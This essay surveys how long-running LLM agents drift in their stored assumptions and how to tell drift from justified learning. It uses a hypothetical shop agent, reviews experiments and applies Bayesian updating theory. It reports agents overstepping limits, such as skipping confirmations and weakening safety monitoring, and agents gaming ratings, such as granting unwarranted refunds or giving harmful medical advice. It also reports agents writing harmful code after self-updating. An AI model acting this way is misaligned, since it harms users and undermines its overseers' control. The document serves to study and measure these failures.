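# Telling learning apart from drift in agents that revise their own working assumptions

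## What does it mean for an agent to revise its working assumptions?

A long-running AI agent runs a language model over many steps or sessions and carries stored information from one to the next. As it works, it writes notes that contain facts it has come across, rules for its own conduct, and summaries of what happened. It later reads these notes, acts on them, and rewrites them. An agent that a business started in January may therefore behave quite differently by March, even though nobody has retrained the model.

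An agent's working assumptions are the claims and rules that it stores and relies on in later steps. A change to a working assumption is learning if the evidence the agent had justifies it, and drift if not. Drift is often gradual. For example, an agent may leave a qualification out of a summary, later treat a guess as a rule, and then base the next week's work on that rule. Learning and drift are hard to tell apart because both appear as edits to text.

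### How an agent carries information forward

Training sets a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers at its core. The weights don't change in ordinary use, and the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, contrasts this with the human brain, where training never stops and the model itself is the memory. Training a language model takes too much energy and computing power to be practical all the time, so software outside the model stores information and supplies it to the model later.

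Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) sorts what the harness supplies by timescale. The prompt sets the current goal and constraints, a skill is a reusable procedure for a type of task, and memory preserves facts and experience over the long run. Gu lists drift, over-generalization and pollution as the typical failures of memory.

At each step, a model can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A job that lasts for days produces far more text than that. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a common remedy called compaction. When the conversation nears the limit, the model summarizes it and continues in a new window with the summary in place of the original. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps design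 decisions and unresolved bugs and discards redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that if the summary cuts too much, the agent loses details whose importance only shows later. No summary fully avoids this risk because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts it, the agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

The other remedy is to keep notes in files outside the window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for Claude Code: instructions that people write, and an "auto memory" that Claude writes for itself, with entries such as build commands and debugging insights. Every session starts with an empty window, then loads the instructions and the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of the memory index. The agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. An agent that runs indefinitely keeps repeating this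 cycle. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes such an agent as sleeping most of the time, waking when an event arrives, doing its task, saving information about what happened and going back to sleep.

Early systems mostly stored records and retrieved them by rules the developers had set. Newer ones have the agent make a series of decisions about how to maintain its memory. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) list four such decisions, which are adding, updating, deleting and retrieving entries. Agents also condense successful runs into saved procedures, which they follow on similar tasks.

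Some systems also clean up an agent's store between sessions, and Anthropic's *Dreams* documents one example. The agent makes small, local edits, so its store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A scheduled pass reads the store together with up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and leaves the old store unchanged. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the developer can let such updates take effect automatically or review them first.

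Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give a compact notation for all this. They write the agent's state at step *t* as

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ),

where M stands for the model's weights, C for the text that conditions it (prompts, memory, written procedures), T for its tools and W for the way the parts fit together. An update then has the form

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ).

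The new state depends on the old state, the record τ of what the agent observed and did, and feedback r about how things went. Working assumptions sit mainly in C, though a procedure the agent saves as runnable code belongs to T. Some agents also change M by training on data they generate. Unlike an edit to text, a change to M cannot be reversed exactly.

The formula does not specify whether a change is justified. It fits both an update rule that carries over every fact accurately and one that garbles one fact in ten. Calling a particular change learning adds the claim that the record, together with everything the agent had received before, supports the new text.

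### What the agent takes for granted

In a hypothetical example, a small shop uses an agent to keep its shelves full. The agent starts up when stock runs low or a supplier writes. It compares prices, places orders, logs deliveries and keeps a file of notes, one of which reads "supplier A delivers within three days".

That is an assumption about the world, and it can be checked against actual deliveries. The same file holds assumptions about the task ("the owner would rather pay more than run out of stock"), permissions ("orders under $500 need no approval"), and methods ("count delivery time from the day of dispatch"). Real agents store methods too. The legal-technology company Harvey, a customer Anthropic describes, runs agents that remember workarounds for particular file types between sessions.

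These assumptions need different kinds of evidence. The owner is the main authority on what the task is, but a note about what the owner wants can be hard to separate from a goal or a standard, and revising those raises other problems. A permission exists only if somebody has granted it. Thirty large orders without a complaint show that nobody has objected so far, which is weak support for a note that reads "approval not needed". Assumptions about methods deserve particular suspicion because they determine what the agent counts as evidence. If the agent starts measuring delivery time from the day of the order instead of the day of dispatch, supplier A will seem slower even if nothing about its deliveries has changed.

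It also matters whether anything besides the note enforces a rule. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's software enforces certain settings whatever the model decides, while instruction files and memory only influence what the model does. If the shop's payment system rejects every order above $500, a mistaken note about the limit leads to one failed order. If the note is the only limit, anyone who can edit it, including the agent, can change the limit.

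The word "belief", used in theories of rational change of mind, is convenient for agents too. Here it means a commitment that guides action, with no claim about an inner life. If the shop's agent times its orders on the assumption that supplier A delivers within three days, it holds that belief. A sentence stored in a file is not a belief unless it guides action. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on belief revision and memory in AI agents, separates stored memory from the "operative context", the information that actually guides behavior. If an agent loads only the first 200 lines of an index, an entry on line 300 does not guide its behavior until the agent finds it. The paper treats the opposite case as the more serious problem: outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information steers the agent while the user sees no sign of it.

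### One entry, three edits

Over two months, the agent changes its entry on supplier A three times. The table shows the wording alongside two histories, either of which could have produced it.

| Wording of the entry | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier A usually delivers within three days, sometimes five." | Two of the last eight parcels took five days, according to the carrier's tracking. | One parcel took five days because the agent had entered the wrong street number. The note omits the reason. |
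| "Allow five days for supplier A." | Five of the next six parcels took five days, and supplier A writes that it has moved to a more distant warehouse. | No parcel has arrived since. A clean-up pass shortens the entry and drops "usually". |
| "Supplier A is slow. Use supplier B for anything urgent." | Ten trial orders from supplier B all arrived within two days. | A later session reads "allow five days" and turns it into a verdict. The agent has never ordered from supplier B. |

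The agent learned in the first history and drifted in the second, but its notes are identical in both. A reader who has only the file and all its earlier versions cannot tell which history took place.

The second history can happen without a dramatic mistake. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) treats each round of consolidation as a lossy rewrite that drops useful details and introduces spurious rules. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that rewriting can change when an event supposedly happened, and can turn something planned or uncertain into something that took place. The change from "sometimes five" to "allow five days" is a similar loss of uncertainty. How often current agents make such changes has to be measured.

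Better records of edits narrow the problem but don't remove it. In the system that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, and the agent's own edits record which session made them. The shop's owner could find out when "usually" disappeared and which session removed it, but would still have to read that session's transcript and the delivery log to learn whether there was a reason. Asking the agent to state its reasons in the entry is of limited help, because "based on recent deliveries" would fit the first edit in both histories. Some harnesses, including Gu's own system CheetahClaws, attach a confidence score to each entry, but the score needs support as much as the entry does.

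A simple rule for settling conflicts is not enough either. If an agent always replaces a contradicted entry with the latest value, it will be right when supplier A has moved its warehouse, but it will store a mistake when the latest value comes from the misaddressed parcel.

### Change, persistence and the evidence behind them

An agent can also go wrong by leaving an entry alone, so there are four cases to distinguish. All four can arise with the entry's original wording, "supplier A delivers within three days". If ten of the last twelve parcels took five days and the agent rewrites the entry, the change is justified. If it rewrites the entry because of the parcel it misaddressed, it has drifted. If forty parcels arrive on time, one comes late in a snowstorm, and the agent keeps the entry, that is justified persistence. If it keeps the entry after ten of twelve parcels arrive late, and attributes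 each delay to bad luck, that is unjustified persistence, or entrenchment.

Entrenchment also includes becoming more confident in an assumption without new evidence. The agent might read its own note in ten sessions and count each reading as a confirmation, though no parcel has arrived in the meantime. The note's wording can stay the same, so a monitor that checks only for edits would miss this.

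Real cases will often mix learning with drift. The agent may be right to revise its assumption but change it too much, for example by writing six days when the deliveries support a move from three to four.

It is harder to decide which evidence counts, because agents discard so much of it. In the second history, the session that wrote "supplier A is slow" had only "allow five days" to go on, and the step from one to the other was fairly small. Judged session by session, the agent looks almost reasonable. It makes more sense to judge the agent over its whole run and to include evidence it received but later discarded. Otherwise, drift could count as learning if the agent deleted the records that contradicted its new assumption.

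A justified revision can also produce a false entry. Suppose the agent sees ten late parcels and revises its entry to five days, not knowing that supplier A hired a faster carrier that morning. The revision is justified, but the new entry is false. Suppose instead that supplier A moves its warehouse, without telling anyone, in the same week that the other agent revises its entry because of its own addressing error. Five days is now correct, but only by luck. A monitor that graded entries for accuracy would fail the agent that learned and pass the one that drifted. Accuracy still matters, and over many revisions an agent that follows its evidence should usually do better than one that does not. But a single correct entry is poor evidence of how the agent arrived at it, which matters because the agent will revise its next entry the same way.

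### Why drift can be corrosive

Much drift is harmless. If the agent comes to prefer a different layout for its order list for no reason, the shop loses nothing. And as long as the agent keeps ordering from supplier A, it keeps seeing how long parcels take, so it has a fair chance of noticing if its figure for delivery time is wrong.

The damage starts when later steps build on the error. After recording supplier A as slow, the agent orders earlier, ties up the shop's money in extra stock, and writes in its quarterly summary that supplier A is unreliable. Correcting the first entry now leaves the later entries and decisions based on it in place. According to Lam and colleagues, errors accumulate and persist in a memory that the agent rewrites, whereas an error in older systems that search a fixed collection of documents stays within a single lookup.

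Drift can also weaken the agent's ability to correct it. Once the agent sends urgent orders to supplier B, it receives fewer parcels from supplier A. If it drops supplier A entirely, no delivery will ever contradict the note. Drift in methods can weaken correction further. An agent whose notes read "no need to log arrival dates for small orders" has stopped collecting the evidence that would expose a mistake. Compaction may also have removed the only mention of the wrong street number.

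杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese-language news report, describes a case of this sort from a video game. Claude had noted the wrong position for a building and, following that note, went round in circles until a clean-up pass found the error and rewrote the entry. The pass could do this because it compared the notes with the original session logs, which Claude had not revised.

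## How far do the assumptions of today's agents move, and what moves them?

To study how far a model's assumptions move, researchers usually give it some experience and compare its answers or actions before and after. They have found large changes in models that debate, read, trade stocks or keep notes. They have also found that some models rely on an outdated fact even when given the new one. Most of these experiments measure how much a model changes, but few address whether the change was justified.

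### Opinions after debate and reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how far conversation and reading can shift a model's positions. The researchers first asked the model to choose between two opposing positions, such as supporting or opposing a ban on single-use plastics. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of action implied a position, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. The model then filled its context window with conversation or reading, and the researchers repeated the questions and tasks.

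In the debates, two models argued over moral dilemmas and over requests that one model would accept and another refuse. In the persuasion runs, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. In the remaining runs, which covered 51 political survey questions, the model either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a topic on the web and wrote a report.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position changed, with stated positions first and actions second. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on facts.

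| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The model that changed most differed by setting. GPT-5 changed most in conversation, but its stated positions hardly moved after research. Grok 4 changed most after reading. Reading generally moved models' stated positions toward the politics of the text.

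The models' actions often didn't match their stated positions. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed a quarter of its stated positions but 40% of its actions. In the persuasion runs, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, whereas actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Even when the totals are similar, the changes in stated positions and in actions may concern different questions. If a belief is a commitment that guides action, interviewing an agent is a poor way to find out what it believes. The shop owner would learn more from the dates on which the agent reorders than from asking it how fast supplier A is.

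### Holding on to an assigned goal

An agent's assumptions about its task matter more to its owner than its opinions on unrelated topics. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set one goal, such as maximizing profit. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent toward a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, which required buying different stocks. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

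The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal when left alone, and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the profit goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the assigned goal, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal, reduced drift significantly for both goals.

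Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to their own. The longer they had pursued it, the more they drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost completely to its own goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were also more likely to keep stocks that no longer fitted their goal than to buy new ones that didn't fit it. When the researchers asked each model to state its goal at the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually named one at odds with its instructions. Its assumption about its task had changed even though the original instruction was still at the top of its context.

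Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model except GPT-4o mini. The newer models were then made to take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Even when it reasoned at length before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and after a 32-step detour only GPT-5.1 did. Several models invested new money correctly but left the inherited holdings unchanged.

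This matters for long-running agents because each new session takes over from an earlier one. But the pressure test used only one drifted run as the earlier session, and the effect depended heavily on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents sort a queue of emergency-room patients by an assigned rule, most models recovered from the same kind of handover. They suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how later models handle taking over from a drifted run.

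### Memory that changes conduct

In the trading tests, the agents worked with one growing transcript. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store and reuse what they have learned. One of them, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded.

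They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a small test of one model, so the exact timing means little. But it shows that drift can be sudden, and a monitor that checks only for slow trends could miss it.

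Comparing an agent that updates itself with a copy that doesn't gives better evidence that the updates caused a change in behaviour. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools during a series of everyday tasks, and the other could not. Both then faced new tasks that they could complete safely.

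The self-updating agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also acted unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. This gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the self-updating agent acted unsafely and its twin did not. Across all the task versions the researchers tried, the self-updating agents acted unsafely 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). These rates give a fairer estimate of the effect of updating, but they don't show how often agents act unsafely in ordinary use, because the search kept rewriting tasks to bring out failures.

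Reports on newer models are mixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that agents still picked up harmful shortcuts from memory and reused unsafe tools, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But they also reported that being active on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, may not make agents less safe.

### Facts that should have replaced older ones

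An agent can also fail to revise an assumption when it should. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, studied cases in which the current fact is in the agent's context but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version. They call this "state drift", but it is closer to entrenchment, because the agent keeps an assumption that the evidence has overturned.

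The first test put every fact the model needed in the prompt, to rule out failures of search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two other models, acting as judges, agreed that 16 of the 36 errors came from stale or incomplete facts. Human annotators blamed this cause less often, so 16 is best read as an upper limit. By the judges' count, this was the most common type of error, though it affected only about 5% of the questions.

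Fan and colleagues then wrote 234 long conversations designed to mislead a careless reader. Figures change, exceptions expire, and people mention an old value more often than the current one. With the full conversation in context, the best model they tested, GPT-5.4-Nano, answered 27.7% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% correctly, and in 64% of cases it gave the answer that a reader who had lost track would give. Stronger models may do better, since these are small, cheap models and the researchers ran the DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched off.

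One trap especially relevant to agents that keep notes is failing to recalculate something when a figure it depends on changes. The shop's agent might correctly record that supplier A now takes five days to deliver, yet still reorder at the stock level it worked out for three. The entry on supplier A would look fine, but the shelves would be empty for two days. A memory system that marks replaced facts and records which facts depend on which raised DeepSeek's score from 14.9% to 36.3%. Marking replaced facts accounted for the largest part of the gain. The same researchers designed the system and the traps, so the system probably helps less elsewhere.

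### Five causes

These experiments, and a few that test the mechanism more directly, suggest five causes of unjustified change. The evidence is much better for some causes than for others, and more than one can operate at once.

**Lossy summarising.** When the assistants in the SEABench experiment could revise only their memory procedures, they acted unsafely in 89 of 240 tests. Das and colleagues report that these failures often followed an update that dropped when or where a piece of information applied. The comparison with a twin shows that self-updating as a whole made a difference, but it can't isolate the effect of a particular lost qualification. For that, researchers would need two agents that differ only in the affected entry.

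**Reading one's own notes as evidence.** An agent that finds a claim in its memory may give it more weight than whatever originally supported it. The evidence for this is indirect. In written reasoning by the model Kimi K2.5, Das and colleagues found unsupported claims that went uncorrected in 69.6% of cases after self-updating, compared with 43.3% for the twin. When Shao and colleagues told agents to use their memories only for reference and decide independently, the coding agent's refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Undue trust in memory therefore seems to explain part of the damage, but most of it remained despite the instruction.

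A model whose context contains many examples of a behavior tends to continue that behavior. Arike and colleagues tested whether this explains why agents had trouble returning to their goal after a detour. When they replaced the detour with meaningless text of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, the agents became more likely to go wrong as the amount of nonsense grew. The models most prone to this also tended to be the ones that had drifted before, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

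In a more direct test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B kept failing to adopt the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not reason at length. When Claude did reason at length, it usually switched. For a shop, this suggests that changing an agent's instructions may not be enough if its history is full of the old behavior.

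**Social pressure.** In the trading task, messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness swayed it more than blunt demands did. For example, a stakeholder's email about struggling pension funds could draw it away from its emissions goal. Pressure can also come from how people treat an agent. For *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions in which agents summarized technical documents. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly, while the rest had adequate work rejected five or six times without a proper explanation.

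After the repetitive work, agents sometimes expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. They passed this attitude on when the researchers asked them to write notes to future agents. One agent advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Hall and Nguyen suggest that the models act out attitudes to work that they learned from human writing, and don't take the behavior as a sign of consciousness. An agent can learn something about its manager from an unexplained rejection, but very little about other managers, and the agent that reads its note may work for a different one.

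**Selection of what seemed to work.** The refund rule at round 60 is the clearest case, and Shao and colleagues tested the same mechanism in 40 invented scenarios. They gave seven models a record of past actions and people's ratings of them, followed by a new request. In one medical scenario, reassurance had been rated highly, and the model told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had scored well at the expense of the user or the business. No model did so without the record. Because the researchers wrote the records, the result shows that a misleading memory can lead to harmful choices, but not how often agents would write such a memory themselves.

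A high rating is evidence that the customer was pleased, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that the refund was right. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about permissions: success shows that an update was useful, but it does not authorize the agent to apply the update more widely. In the SEABench experiment, some agents treated urgency or completeness as permission to skip a confirmation. According to ABC News, OpenAI described related behavior in October 2026, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

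### How much of this movement is drift?

The 54.7% and 27.2% that Geng and colleagues measured are rates of change, and some unknown part of each may be justified, because a debate can contain good arguments and a book can contain facts new to the reader. A model whose answers never changed would get a perfect score on a test of stability but would be useless as a purchasing agent. If GPT-5 changes its position on a moral dilemma because its opponent pointed out a consequence it had overlooked, it has learned something.

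The researchers tried to find out which parts of the reading material changed the models' positions. On a smaller set of ten survey topics, they removed the sentences closest in meaning to each topic and had the models read the rest. After conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions with the full text and 90% with 200 sentences removed. For other combinations of model and text, the rate rose or fell without a clear pattern. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing influences models more than specific information does. If so, much of the change is hard to justify. But a sentence can be relevant to a topic without resembling it. For example, a general argument against regulation is relevant to a ban on plastics even if it never mentions plastics, and this method would not remove it. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

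The trading experiments give stronger evidence of drift because the system prompt states what the agent should do. Even so, an agent could reasonably treat a stakeholder's email as news about what the fund wants, unless the prompt rules that out. Menon and colleagues found that some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini failed to follow its goal fully until the prompt said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. The agent had misread its task from the start rather than drifting from it.

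Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, build the distinction between revision and drift into the design of their test. They assembled 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations between a user and a model. In some conversations the user receives new evidence. In others there is none, but the exchange gives the model an opening to nudge the user toward a different view. After each conversation, the model estimates what the user now believes. Their evidence sensitivity index is

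ESI = Uₑ − U₀,

where Uₑ is the share of conversations with new evidence after which the model's estimate changes noticeably, and U₀ is the same share for the conversations without evidence. A model that updates only when there is evidence scores 1, and a model that updates equally often either way scores 0. If the shop's agent rewrote its entry on supplier A in eight of ten sessions with new delivery records and in two of ten without, it would score 0.6.

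When the models could look up earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 on the index, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19. So these models, all from 2024, responded more to evidence than to its absence, though by widely varying margins. But the index measures how well a model follows the user's beliefs, not how well it manages its own. It also ignores the direction of a change, so an agent that learned deliveries had become slower and shortened its estimate to two days would get full credit for updating.

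A second measure in BeliefShift, the drift coherence score, has a more basic problem. It equals one minus the average similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the true change in the user's belief. It covers only conversations without new evidence, where the user's belief should stay the same. If the belief does stay the same, the formula gives a similarity of zero, and the model scores a perfect 1 however far its estimate has moved. Myakala and colleagues report scores between 0.57 and 0.81, so either the users' beliefs did change in those conversations or the team didn't use the published formula. Their finding that models good at following real changes are bad at resisting drift rests partly on this score, so it needs better support.

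The evidence sensitivity index is the more useful idea, but it requires somebody to have already sorted the sessions by whether they contain evidence. The designers of a simulation know which conversations do because they wrote them. In the shop, the parcel that the agent sent to the wrong street number produces a new delivery record. A simple sorting rule would count that session as containing evidence and credit the agent for an unjustified revision. Somebody has to judge what the record supports before the index can separate learning from drift.

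These studies can't show how common drift is in ordinary use. None of them uses a representative sample of working agents, and their designers chose scenarios that would reveal failures, such as pressure from stakeholders, misleading ratings and conversations full of traps. In a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues call for evaluations that follow agents through many updates instead of measuring them once. Estimating how common drift is in ordinary use would also require a random sample of the changes working agents make and the evidence each agent received before making them.

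## What does Bayesian coherence require of a change of mind?

Bayesian epistemology represents degrees of belief, or credences, as numbers between 0 and 1, and uses probability theory to determine how they should fit together and change. It is the most exact account available of how to respond to evidence, so it is a natural place to look for a criterion that separates learning from drift. An agent's notes rarely contain credences, but its actions can imply them. If the shop's agent will pay up to $20 to avoid a $100 loss from a late delivery, it acts as if the chance of a late delivery were about 20%.

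Bayesians require two things of credences. At any one time, they should obey the laws of probability: no credence is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Bayesians call such credences coherent. The other requirement, conditionalization, concerns change. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, state it for an agent that learns a claim E with certainty, learns nothing more, and gave E a credence above zero beforehand. Its new credence in any claim A should then be

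new(A) = old(A | E) = old(A and E) / old(E).

The agent drops the possibilities that E rules out and keeps the remaining ones in their old proportions.

### One late parcel, counted twice

Suppose the shop's agent has a credence of 0.80 that supplier A is reliable, meaning it ships orders promptly. Parcels from a reliable supplier arrive on time with probability 0.9, and parcels from an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Now suppose a parcel from supplier A arrives late.

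Beforehand, the agent's credence in "reliable and late" was 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and its credence in "unreliable and late" was 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so it expected a late parcel with probability 0.18. Its credence that supplier A is reliable should now fall from 0.80 to 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. An on-time parcel would have raised it from 0.80 to 0.72 / 0.82, or 0.88.

The agent writes a note about the delay. In its next session it reads the note and treats it as a second late delivery. Repeating the calculation from 0.44 gives 0.14. One late parcel, counted twice, has moved the agent's odds from four to one in the supplier's favor to about six to one against.

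The arithmetic is correct, but the agent has misidentified what it learned, which is that its file contains a note about a delay it already knew of. If it logs every delay, the note was bound to be there whether or not supplier A is reliable, so reading it should leave the credence at 0.44. A session that starts again from 0.80 should use the note to update once, because that credence doesn't yet reflect the delay. Before an agent reuses a stored credence, it needs to know which deliveries that credence already reflects.

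### A sure profit for the bookmaker

David Lewis devised the best-known argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, as Michael Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. In this argument, a bookmaker knows how the agent changes its mind but knows no more about the supplier than the agent does. The bookmaker offers only bets that the agent considers fair at the time.

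Suppose the agent has a settled policy of double counting, and supplier A's dispatch records will eventually show whether the supplier is reliable. Before the parcel is due, the agent pays $44.44 for a ticket worth $100 if supplier A is reliable. The bookmaker will refund the price if the parcel arrives on time. The agent also accepts a side bet that wins $25.13 if the parcel is late and loses $5.52 if it isn't, which is fair at a 0.18 probability of lateness. If the parcel is late, the agent counts the delay twice, values the ticket at $13.79, and sells it back at that price.

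| Agent's gain or loss | Late, A reliable | Late, A unreliable | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket | +$55.56 | −$44.44 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$25.13 | +$25.13 | −$5.52 |
| Selling the ticket back | −$86.21 | +$13.79 | no sale |
| Total | −$5.52 | −$5.52 | −$5.52 |

The agent loses about 0.055 per unit staked whatever happens, which is the difference between the two credences (0.307) multiplied by the probability of a late parcel (0.18). Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the general theorem that anyone with a fixed rule other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss of this kind, and anyone who conditionalizes is not.

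A purchasing agent is unlikely to meet such a bookmaker, but Christensen (1996) argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that the sure loss matters as a symptom of beliefs that don't fit together, not as a threat to the agent's money. In the example, the agent's beliefs conflict if it endorses its own policy, because it then puts two prices, $44.44 and $13.79, on the same refundable ticket. An agent can follow a policy without endorsing it. Christensen describes someone who, on hearing that a friend is trying to quit smoking, would become confident out of sheer emotion that the friend will succeed. That person need not think now that the confidence would be reasonable. Likewise, an agent that double-counts out of habit may have no fault in its current credences, only in how it will later revise them.

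A more serious gap is that Lewis's argument assumes the agent always responds to the same evidence in the same way. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs can draw different conclusions from the same delivery log. Suppose that after a late parcel the agent revises its probability to 0.14 half the time and to 0.75 the other half. The average is 0.44, and by another of Pettigrew's theorems no bookmaker can be sure of a profit. Pettigrew also shows that almost any single change is compatible with some random policy that gives no bookmaker a sure profit, as long as the agent ends up certain of the evidence it learned. A monitor therefore can't use the betting argument to fault a single revision from 0.80 to 0.14 without knowing the agent's policy, which a file of edits doesn't contain.

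### Accuracy instead of money

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) replaces betting losses with the value of having accurate beliefs. A common way to measure inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, so a credence of x has an inaccuracy of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. Before the parcel arrives, the agent can ask which credence it should hold if the parcel turns out late. Judged by its current credences, holding 0.44 then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.247 and holding 0.14 has one of 0.341, so the agent expects its own double counting to make it less accurate.

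Greaves and Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected value of this sort. The argument also counts against the random policy. Both 0.14 and 0.75 lie 0.307 away from 0.44, so the expected penalty is again 0.341. This assumes that the random draw is unrelated to the supplier. If the agent could treat the draw as a clue, the policy might be defensible. Pettigrew shows that the parallel argument about practical decisions also depends on whether the draw can count as a clue.

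*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* argues that when an agent breaks the rule, some other combination of earlier and later credences would be more accurate in total than its own, however things turn out. This later argument, which Pettigrew attributes to Briggs and Pettigrew, doesn't rely on what the agent expects.

The Greaves and Wallace result depends on conditions that agents learning from notes may not meet. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the proof requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case, and requires the agent to be certain that whatever it learns is true. The shop's agent might learn "the parcel was late" on one occasion and "the parcel was late and it snowed" on another, which overlap, and its notes can be wrong. Schoenfield proves that in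 general the policy the agent expects to be most accurate is to conditionalize on the fact that it learned E, which may be more or less informative than E itself. If the carrier always reports snow, a report that says only "late" is a sign that it didn't snow, so the delay is stronger evidence against the supplier. If summaries sometimes garble the log, "my file contains a note of a delay" is weaker evidence than a delay the agent observed.

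### Evidence the agent is unsure of

Often an agent doesn't become certain of anything. The carrier's tracking page might show two conflicting dates and leave the agent 70% confident that the parcel was late. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the possibilities E₁ to Eₙ are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and experience gives them new credences q₁ to qₙ, then

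new(A) = q₁ · old(A | E₁) + … + qₙ · old(A | Eₙ).

For the shop this gives 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.57. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one possibility gets a credence of 1.

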